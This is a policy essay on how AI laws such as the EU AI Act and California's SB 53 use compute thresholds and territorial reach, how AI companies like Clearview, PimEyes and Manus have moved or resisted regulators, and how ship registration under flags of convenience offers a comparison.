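A system that profiles people, using personal data to evaluate traits such as their work performance or reliability, is always high-risk. This keeps many of the most worrying systems covered, such as software that scores job applicants on their past careers. The difficult cases are tools that prepare material for a decision without scoring anyone. A program that summarises each applicant's file in five lines does preparatory work, but it also determines what the recruiter sees. If it regularly leaves out part-time work, it may affect who gets an interview.

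The provider makes this judgement itself before the product goes on sale, and no official has to approve it. The provider has an incentive to decide that its system is not high-risk, since high-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things. To limit abuse, the Act requires the provider to write down its assessment and show it to a national authority on request. If the authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them can be fined.

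An authority can only ask for an assessment if it knows the system exists, so the Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. For most uses the entry is public and states which condition the provider relies on. To reduce paperwork, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish registration but keep the duty to write the assessment. Parliament and the member states' governments restored registration in the amendments they agreed in May 2026.

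Judging by New York City's hiring law, EU lawmakers were right to keep the registration requirement. Under the New York law, a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor breach, whereas a register entry is a claim that a journalist or a competitor can challenge. However, a provider that ignores the registration rule leaves no entry. The 2026 amendments also postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2027, so there isn't yet a meaningful count of how many providers rely on Article 6(3).

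### Open-source models, general-purpose labels and changes of role

The AI Act's open-source exemption depends partly on the size threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk class does not have to prepare technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, provided that anyone may use, modify and share it and that its weights are public. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users. This addresses the simplest kind of open-washing, in which a provider calls a model open source despite such restrictions.

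As training becomes more efficient, this exemption for open models covers more capable models, even if its wording stays the same. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic-risk duties even if it is open. Once developers can produce the same abilities with less compute than that, they can release the model openly with very few duties unless the Commission designates it. They can't recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. However, open release lets independent researchers examine the model, and closed models with similar abilities have usually been on the market for some time by then.

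The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales materials, which makes it harder to present a specialised system as general-purpose. A company that advertises an exam-marking tool to schools can't easily maintain that it sells an all-purpose assistant. The definition is less useful against a company that doesn't mention schools and lets teachers discover the use themselves.

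In that case the school may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out such a change in advance. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave a school with duties it lacks the staff and access to carry out. Suppliers have honest reasons to exclude uses they haven't tested, so the exclusion alone doesn't show that a supplier is trying to avoid oversight. It is stronger evidence if the supplier keeps selling to schools after writing the exclusion.

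The American state laws address such changes less fully. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. A bank or hospital that uses a frontier model has no duties under these laws, however risky the use.

### The case for keeping a number

A compute threshold is easier to apply than the test in Article 6(3), which has no number. Lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether a summary of a job application is "preparatory", and settling the question may take years of litigation. They are much less likely to disagree about whether training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, once they know what to count. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can plan for its duties, and an auditor can check the total afterwards. Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but accepts these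 advantages, and adds that a threshold can aim to pick out models that deserve a closer look without measuring exactly how capable they are.

A high threshold also exempts almost all developers. An analysis for the California Legislature quotes a statement defending the 10²⁶ threshold on the ground that it reaches only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A university laboratory or a small startup can tell at once that SB 53 doesn't apply to it, without paying for legal advice.

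These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but not to treat a model below the threshold as safe. The EU lets officials bring smaller models under its rules, and this loses little of the threshold's clarity. Other measures also miss things. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies set common limits using pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and Denain studied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Tests of what a model can do would address the concern more directly, though they are slower and easier to dispute.

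In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and after release. If these standards applied to every company, none could escape them by training a smaller model. But small developers would lose the protection that size thresholds give them, unless the baseline requirements were very light.

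Anthropic's narrower proposal would apply its 10²⁵ threshold only to large developers, leaving out most startups. But at sixfold annual progress, lowering a threshold tenfold keeps the same abilities covered for only about 15 months longer, so the procedure for changing the threshold matters more than its level. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of Parliament. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly's analysis. Under the version that became law, a state department makes yearly recommendations, and any change is left to the legislature.

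## Can an AI company escape a law by moving?

A compute threshold applies only to companies that the law covers, even though a training run uses the same amount of computing power in any country. A company may therefore try to escape the law by moving, as Uber did when it took its test cars from California to Arizona. An AI company has more ways to do this than a carmaker because its headquarters, training, servers, staff and customers can all be in different countries. Whether a move works depends on which of these determines if the law applies.

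| What a company could move | A law for which it matters | What moving it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies | May lift the restriction, though the country it leaves may object |
| Model training | UK copyright law, for copying done during training | Can defeat a claim about the training |
| Servers | Illinois's law on face data, if Google's reading had been right | Very little so far |
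| The person who makes the final decision | Possibly the EU AI Act | Untested |
| Customers, and the people whose data it uses | The AI Act and the GDPR | Works, but the company gives up the market or the data |

### The territorial reach of the AI Act

Article 2(1) of the AI Act, in the text held by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, covers three groups of companies that matter here:

- providers that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, wherever they are established
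- deployers that are established or located in the EU
- providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries, if the system's output is used in the EU.

Suppose a Texas company makes software that marks exams. If it sells the software to a school in Lyon, the EU AI Act applies to it as a provider on the EU market. If it keeps the software in Texas, marks scanned papers there and emails the results, the Act still applies, because the school uses the output in France. These provisions don't depend on where the servers are or where the training took place, so moving either one doesn't by itself take a company outside the Act. The Act would also still apply to a European company that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept its European customers.

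The rule on output mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A foreign developer that keeps its model off the EU market therefore seems to have no duties for the model, even if another foreign company builds it into a system and sends the results to the EU. The second company would have duties for that system.

Recital 22 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with circumvention, refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, while the article requires only that the output is used there. Suppose a Canadian consultancy writes an AI-assisted report for a client in Toronto, who forwards it to an office in Paris. The article's wording covers the consultancy, but the recital suggests that it shouldn't. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a company might gain little by declaring that its output isn't meant for Europe.

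The article is weakest against the argument, described by Yew and colleagues, that only a human decision entered the EU. For example, an employee of an online lender in New York might refuse a loan applicant in Spain after reading an AI system's recommendation to refuse. The lender could say that only the employee's decision reached Spain. The CJEU rejected a similar argument under the GDPR in the SCHUFA case, but no court has applied its reasoning to the AI Act. If one did, adding an employee who almost always followed the system would not help the lender. The lender would need employees who made the decisions themselves, which would also reduce the risk.

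A company could make the same argument with a simple program in place of the employee. Yew and colleagues imagine a company whose AI models, all outside the EU, tag the speech, images and sound in a video. A rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the tags into one label, and only the label goes to a video search service in Europe. The company could argue that the label is the output of ordinary software, although nearly everything in it came from AI.

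### Google's servers and Stability AI's training

Lawmakers have worried about servers moving abroad since the early years of the web. Yew and colleagues quote 1998 testimony in which Robert Litan doubted that any agency could discipline website operators who moved their servers offshore.

Google was sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of face data and other physical identifiers. It argued that the law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the federal district court refused to dismiss the case. The court focused on the photographs from which Google had extracted the data, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address. The ruling came early in the case and did not settle where the conduct took place. But if Google's argument had succeeded,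 any company could have avoided the law by renting servers in another state.

The place of training mattered much more in a British copyright case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It dropped its claim about the training.

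Getty then relied on a rule against importing "infringing copies". It argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done so in Britain, and that importing the model was therefore unlawful (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). A win would have made the law apply where a company supplies a model as well as where it trains one. The High Court rejected the argument in November 2025. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not decide whether the training had infringed copyright, because Getty had withdrawn that claim.

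Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether something can be an infringing copy if nobody made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

There is no sign that Stability AI chose where to train its model to avoid British law. But under a rule tied to the place of copying, a company that trains abroad because electricity is cheap gets the same protection as one that does so to avoid a lawsuit. The AI Act may have a related gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues point out that it is still unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU.

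### Clearview AI in the British courts

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to their sources. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

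The UK's version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over Clearview. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025, and held that working for foreign police and government agencies did not take Clearview outside UK law. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Upper Tribunal held that the law covers processing "related to" monitoring that somebody else carries out. It also held that automated collection and profiling can be monitoring even if no person is watching. On this reading, a developer that supplies a tool from abroad could come under UK law because of what its customers do with it.

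Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether processing for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, argues that only states can claim this exemption. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business.

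If the court accepts the argument about foreign clients, a company abroad might be able to process British residents' faces outside UK law as long as it sells the results only to foreign governments. If the court upholds the Upper Tribunal's decision, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine was justified.

### Jurisdiction without enforcement

Regulators in the EU had less trouble establishing jurisdiction. Greece and Italy each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The Greek authority reasoned that the company monitored people in Greece even though it offered no services there, according to PPC Land. In May 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders that in effect required it to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). A French penalty brought the total to roughly €100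 million. noyb, an Austrian digital-rights group, notes that Clearview never challenged these decisions in court.

Clearview had not paid any of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms. Clearview's chief legal officer said in 2024 that the company had no office or customers in the EU and did nothing that would subject it to the GDPR.

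A regulator can do little at that point, as Solomon's account shows. Greece sent its penalty notice through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York. In September 2024, the consulate reported that nobody had come to receive it. The tax authority that would normally collect the fine had no Greek assets to seize. No treaty requires American authorities to collect European administrative fines, and a 2021 study for the EU's data protection board had warned that many countries don't recognise such penalties. Italy's government lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. A Greek official said the authority had chosen the maximum penalty for its symbolic value and did not expect to receive the money.

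By contrast, TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay a £12.7 million fine that the UK regulator had imposed in 2023 over its handling of children's data, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). TikTok had an estimated 1.75 million British users under 13 in 2020, so the UK is clearly a market it wants to keep. Experts told Solomon that EU regulators have also succeeded against Google, Amazon and Meta, which all have an established presence in the EU.

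Clearview can still be sued at home in the United States. It settled with Americans who accused it of misusing their photographs, but a federal appeals court later vacated the settlement, partly because its benefits for some of them were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

European authorities have started looking for people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and began investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. The earlier efforts had not led to any payment by then.

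Clearview was an American company from the start, so it didn't relocate, but its case shows what a relocating company could hope for. To be as hard to reach as Clearview, a company has to do without European customers, offices and bank accounts, which would be a serious loss for most businesses. Clearview can do without them because it gets its European photographs for free and its paying customers are elsewhere.

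### PimEyes and its changing addresses

PimEyes is the clearest candidate for an AI company using a haven. Its website lets anyone search for a person by face. Its Polish founders sold it in 2020, and its terms later directed questions to a company in Belize City, according to Biometric Update.

A person whose face appeared in PimEyes's results complained to the Hamburg data protection authority in July 2020. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the company claimed at different times during the proceedings to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and it now seems to be in Dubai. After more than five years, the authority concluded that PimEyes had probably broken the law. But it sent only an information letter, saying that the company was in Dubai and didn't answer enquiries.

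On 30 April 2026 noyb sued the authority, as MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026) reported. The group says the authority apparently never checked whether any of the addresses were real. It also lists steps that don't depend on the address, such as freezing the company's funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data and acting directly against its managing director.

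These claims come from a party to a lawsuit, and nobody has shown why PimEyes changed its address. A sale could explain one move. The company also disputes that the rules on face data apply to it. It told Solomon's Italian partner that it doesn't process biometric data and only compares images by "photo indexing", so it relies on a favourable description of its technology as well as a distant address. If noyb is right that nobody verified the addresses, PimEyes may not have had to move anything, because a statement on its website was enough to persuade the regulator to stop.

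### Manus and its sale to Meta

Butterfly Effect is the best-documented case of an AI company changing countries to gain a legal advantage. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Two months later, the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it bypass US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

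Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating almost at once, and China's planning agency later ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). But *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

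The move therefore worked against the United States but not against China. The American restriction depended on Manus being a Chinese company, which it could change by incorporating elsewhere. China wanted to keep AI talent and intellectual property out of American hands, and it treated technology developed in China as its concern even after the company had left.

China also got two companies with headquarters elsewhere to comply, which European regulators never managed with Clearview. The most likely explanation is that Meta, Manus or its founders still had ties to China that they didn't want to lose, though this is an inference. The case is limited as evidence about AI oversight because Manus moved to avoid investment rules, and no duty to test or monitor its agent seems to have played a part.

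### Threats to leave and withheld products

Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might quit the EU if the coming rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed and was still selling its models in Europe in 2026. It had also temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over a regulatory dispute, according to *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023).

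A threat to leave made while lawmakers are still drafting a law is also lobbying, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do once the law is in force. Leaving the EU would mean losing one of the world's largest markets, which the company keeps if its threat works.

Some companies have made smaller withdrawals. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They also mention that Google and Meta made an earlier, more complete exit from China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

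Withholding a product is usually avoidance in the ordinary sense, because Europeans get neither the product nor its risks. It doesn't help a company that wants European revenue. Regulation can still leave Europeans worse off this way, especially if the product was safe and the company stayed away only because it couldn't tell what the law required. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is unsure of the law, delaying to pressure lawmakers, or not ready to release the product.

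Some evidence, though, suggests that companies are not generally moving to avoid the AI Act. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This figure doesn't measure compliance, since a company can cite a law without doing much about it.

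### Are there AI havens?

Writers have predicted AI havens for several years. In 2023, Nussbaum compared AI with offshore finance and imagined a firm that wants to sell election disinformation in a neighbouring country. In this hypothetical, a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, trains it on data from a country with weak privacy law, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. No real company is known to have built such a structure to escape AI rules.

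Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* welcomes the prospect of AI companies moving to escape laws, and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. It mostly praises low taxes, quick incorporation and public funding, and gives no example of a company that moved to any of them to avoid AI oversight. Estonia is also in the EU, so start-ups there have to comply with the AI Act.

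Havens seem to exist for small, disreputable services. Solomon's Italian partner found other face-search websites that operate anonymously, charge in cryptocurrency and use hosts in places such as Belize. A service like this needs few staff and no local office. A company training the largest models has much more to lose, because it needs huge data centres, scarce chips and business customers who expect to know who they are dealing with. Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and cheaper to run, which would let less constrained organisations use them. Falling training costs make that more likely, and could give operators like PimEyes capabilities that only large companies have today.

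There is no public record of an AI company using a data centre at sea or in orbit to escape a law. Doing so would probably gain a company little under the AI Act, because the Act's reach doesn't depend on where a system's servers are. A satellite also remains subject to national law, because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. The choice of registering state could therefore be important, as it is for ships.

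### The model of Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, set out in full in *AI regulation* (2025). The game within one country proceeds in steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
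4. A company that finds the result too costly can withdraw from the market.

The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal. TikTok's payment in Britain was compliance, and Meta's and Apple's delayed launches were partial withdrawals. Clearview is harder to classify, because European regulators extended their reach, yet the outcome looks much as it would have if they had tolerated the evasion. In the model, extending a law's reach is one way to strengthen enforcement, but it may do little against a company with no assets in the country.

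Each government's choice also affects the others. A government that tolerates evasion leaves room for arbitrage. If it insists on its own rules, companies may have to build a separate product for its market or leave. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible global outcomes.

| Global outcome | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries make their own rules and accept some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
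| International harmonisation | Governments coordinate through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking | Convergence in the review of company mergers |
| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect" | Companies adopt one strict market's rules worldwide | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on separate regimes, and companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

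They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on independence over matters such as training data and computing infrastructure but cooperate where both sides gain. They thought a Brussels effect was unlikely in the near future. The dispute over Manus fits that forecast well. The companies that cite the AI Act without being bound by it suggest some Brussels effect, though a weak one. The model gives no probabilities, so neither observation does much to confirm or refute it.

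Lancieri and colleagues also stress that companies can change the rules without moving. They say that technology companies blocked enforcement of the GDPR by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator, and that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in steering EU policy towards its own interests. If they are right, a company might do better to settle under a friendly regulator inside a large market than to leave that market.

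### Is competition between jurisdictions harmful?

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala fears a race to the bottom. If one country requires strict safety tests and another doesn't, a developer that avoids the tests gains an advantage over one that takes them. Other governments then have a reason to relax their rules to keep companies from leaving. Marwala adds that differing rules across countries favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers in every jurisdiction. The article does not name a developer that has moved for this reason.

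A race to the bottom can start without any company moving, as long as governments believe that companies will. Abiri argues that this belief already drives policy, and that governments gain little by acting on it. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so any lead a country gained by dropping safety rules would be brief. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. However, much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation comes from environmental law and may not apply to AI.

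Human Progress argues for competition between governments by comparing them to rival restaurants. When companies can leave, lawmakers have a reason to drop rules that are costly and useless, or that mainly protect established firms from new ones. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, which is another reason to let countries try different ones. Lancieri and colleagues accept that varied local regimes can reflect different national values, and think they can work well when compliance costs are low.

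Lawmakers can learn from different rules only if somebody compares the results. California and Arizona regulated self-driving cars differently, but nobody had made a comprehensive comparison by the time the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash. A company's departure is also ambiguous evidence, because the company could be a careful developer driven away by a bad rule or a careless one avoiding a good safety rule.

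The restaurant comparison works best when the people who choose a rule also bear its consequences. Arizona's voters could replace the officials who had invited Uber to test on their roads. But Greeks whose faces are in Clearview's database have no vote in New York, and the person who complained about PimEyes had no say in the laws of Belize or Dubai. When almost all the harm from such companies falls on people elsewhere, the jurisdiction that attracts them has little reason to tighten its rules.

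## How do flags of convenience work?

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which country supervises their ships. A ship's flag state is the country where its owner registers it, and that country's law governs the ship wherever it sails. A flag of convenience is registration in a country the owner has little real connection to. The industry calls registries that accept foreign owners on easy terms open registries.

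Governments have long tried, with little success, to stop shipowners from choosing the flag of a country that has no real connection to the ship. For AI, the nearest equivalent to rules that depend on a ship's flag is a law that depends on where a company is incorporated, such as the American investment restrictions that stopped applying to Manus when it moved to Singapore.

### Why a ship needs a nationality

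No country owns the high seas, so a ship in mid-ocean needs some other link to a legal system. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), adopted in 1982, gives each ship the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. On the high seas, that state generally has exclusive jurisdiction, so other countries can't enforce their own laws on board. According to *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025), a ship with no valid nationality loses this protection, and any state may enforce its laws against it.

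A flag state can also go to court for its ships. In May 2026 the Marshall Islands won a case at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) against Equatorial Guinea over the tanker *Heroic Idun*. The tribunal awarded about €2 million for a fine imposed on the ship's master and more than $12 million in damages, its highest award to date, according to Reed Smith's *Landmark ITLOS judgment in the M/T Heroic Idun (No. 2) case* (2026).

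In return, Article 94 of UNCLOS requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In practice, the state must have its ships inspected regularly, certify their equipment and crews, and issue their safety and pollution documents. It must also hold an inquiry if one of its ships is involved in an accident on the high seas that kills or seriously injures another country's nationals.

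Article 91 of UNCLOS lets each state decide which ships it will register, but requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship." The convention does not define a genuine link or specify what happens if there isn't one.

### From Panama in 1919 to today's registries

The first foreign ship on Panama's register, the *Belen Quezada*, joined in 1919 and smuggled alcohol between Canada and the United States during Prohibition. In the 1920s, American owners registered passenger ships in Panama to serve drinks on board. Other owners had a more lasting reason to register there, which was to avoid recent US regulations on sailors' hours, pay and food, as well as stricter US safety rules.

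Liberia's registry was a business venture from the start. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, founded it in 1948 through a company he set up with the Liberian government. The government received 25% of the revenue, social programmes in Liberia received 10%, and Stettinius's company kept the rest. Within about 20 years, Liberia's registry had overtaken the United Kingdom's as the world's largest.

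Liberia is again the largest registry. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, measures registries in deadweight tons, the weight their ships can carry. On 1 January 2026, Liberia had 447 million tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 44% of the world's 2.5 billion tons. Most of the ships' owners are based in other countries. Greek companies own the largest fleet, at 397 million tons, followed by Chinese and Japanese companies.

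Registering ships abroad is now normal. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* found that 70% of the world's capacity sailed under a foreign flag at the start of 2025, including 88% of the Greek-owned fleet and 84% of the Japanese. Not all of these are flags of convenience, since an owner may have a substantial business in the country where it registers. *SSMR Vol. 08*, from the German shipping research institute ISL, counted only the ten largest open registries and put their share at 55%.

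Traditional shipping nations responded by competing. The Isle of Man opened a second British register in 1984, and Norway, Denmark and Germany created international registers alongside their national ones. Some writers fear this kind of race between governments over AI, although in shipping many owners had actually left.

### What owners and registries gain

Owners can save on taxes and wages. Panama, for example, exempts foreign owners from income tax and lets them hire crews from any country, whereas a traditional national register usually requires some of the crew to be citizens. In 1999 the American company SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags, which saved it up to $3.5 million per ship each year.

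Some owners also want lighter safety or environmental rules, or secrecy. An owner can put each ship in a separate company and register it in a country that doesn't reveal who controls that company. UNCTAD leaves ships below 1,000 gross tons out of its ownership figures because their true owners are not always known.

These motives have different consequences for oversight. An owner who changes flags to reduce tax may maintain the ship as well as before, while one who wants to avoid inspections probably won't. Changing flags to lower wages is more contentious. Trade unions in rich countries have campaigned against open registries since 1948, arguing that they undermine pay and working conditions. But these registries have also brought jobs and foreign currency to developing countries, which now supply most of the world's seafarers.

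A ship registry can earn a small state a lot of money with very little infrastructure. Around the time of Liberia's civil wars, maritime fees supplied about 70% of the government's revenue. Private companies often run the registry, and Liberia's operates from Virginia in the United States. Because each additional ship brings in fees, a registry has a reason to accept doubtful ones, especially if an oil spill would probably damage another country's coast. But a registry with a bad reputation can lose careful owners, because their ships would face more inspections under its flag.

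### How the tanker *Saiga* changed its flag

ITLOS's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999) describes a reflagging in unusual detail. The *Saiga* was an oil tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. In 1997, its owner moved its registration from Malta to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state.

| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Owner | A company in Nicosia, Cyprus |
| Manager | A company in Glasgow, Scotland |
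| Charterer, which hired the ship | A company in Geneva, Switzerland |
| Master and crew | Ukrainians |
| Owner's local representative | A company formed in Saint Vincent |
| Safety surveys | Classification societies authorised by Saint Vincent |

The owner had to show that the Maltese registration had closed, and Saint Vincent's law required a year's fee with an application for provisional registration. Provisional registration took effect on 12 March. The registry recorded it two weeks later and issued a certificate on 14 April, valid until 12 September. It didn't issue the permanent certificate until 28 November, more than eight months after the ship had changed flags. This is only one ship, but it shows that an owner can use a new flag long before the paperwork is complete.

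Saint Vincent relied on classification societies, private organisations that check whether ships meet technical standards, to survey the *Saiga* at least once a year. This lets a small state supervise ships that rarely visit its ports. But the owner usually pays the society and can look for a more lenient one. The leading societies adopted an agreement in 2009 to discourage this "class hopping".

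Disputes like the one over the *Saiga* were common at ITLOS. Tullio Treves, a judge there, observed that all but two of the disputes the tribunal had decided by then involved reflagged ships or ships with modest connections to their flag states.

### The *Saiga* ruling on the genuine link

On 28 October 1997 Guinean patrol boats attacked and seized the *Saiga*, which had refuelled three fishing boats near Guinea the day before. A Guinean court convicted the master of smuggling and ordered the ship and its cargo confiscated. Saint Vincent brought a case against Guinea, which argued that Saint Vincent had no right to do so.

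Guinea first argued that the *Saiga* had no nationality when it was seized, because the provisional certificate had expired in September and the permanent one did not yet exist. ITLOS rejected this because Saint Vincent had consistently treated the ship as its own, and Guinea had not questioned the registration until October 1998, almost a year into the dispute.

Guinea also argued that Saint Vincent had no genuine link to the ship, because it had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator, and that other countries could therefore ignore the flag. The tribunal noted that a 1956 draft by the UN's International Law Commission had made a genuine link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. Governments dropped that condition from the 1958 convention on the high seas, and UNCLOS also left it out. The tribunal concluded that the link requirement was meant "to secure more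 effective implementation of the duties of the flag State", not to give other states grounds to challenge a registration.

Under Article 94, a country that has clear grounds to believe a ship is badly supervised can report this to the flag state, which must investigate and, if appropriate, act. The complaint goes to the government that may be neglecting its duties. If that government does nothing, the other country still can't disregard the ship's flag.

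The tribunal had good reasons for its ruling. If any coastal state could reject a flag because the owner lived elsewhere, most of the world's merchant fleet would risk losing its legal protection. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho adds that an owner's nationality is a poor guide to how well a state supervises its ships, since Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected registries with limited resources. But the tribunal could have protected these registries and still required a state to have surveyors and records in place before it registers a ship.

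Cavalcanti de Mello Filho would make an exception for "flags of deceit", meaning states that knowingly shelter ships engaged in illegal or dangerous trade. The ship would keep its nationality, but other states could refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. The test would become whether a state is willing to control its ships rather than whether it can. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho acknowledges that willingness can be hard to prove. The *Saiga* judgment is also an obstacle to this reading of the law.

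### The registration treaty of 1986

Governments tried to strengthen the genuine link requirement in UNCTAD's *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* (1986). The treaty would require a flag state to involve its own nationals in either the ownership or the crewing of its ships, but not necessarily both.

Both options are loose. The ownership rule sets no minimum share for nationals. The crewing rule calls for "a satisfactory part" of the crew to be nationals or residents, but allows for a shortage of qualified seafarers in the state. The shipowning company can have its main office elsewhere if it has a representative in the flag state who can answer legal claims. The *Saiga*'s owner might have met that requirement through its company in Saint Vincent.

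Other provisions could have helped more. States would have to keep records identifying a ship's owner and operator, and make sure that people with a legitimate interest could find out who was accountable. They should also ensure that insurance or a fund would cover sailors' wages if an employer failed to pay, which would help crews whose shipowners abandon them on board.

The treaty never entered into force. It needs at least 40 member states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, but the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires* lists only 15. Liberia joined in 2005, but Panama and the Marshall Islands have not. Neither have Greece, China or Japan, where the largest shipowners are. Countries that profit from open registries, or whose companies use them, had little reason to join. The IMO began work on registration guidelines, partly to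 combat fraud, but UNCTAD describes them as non-mandatory.

### Are ships in open registries less safe?

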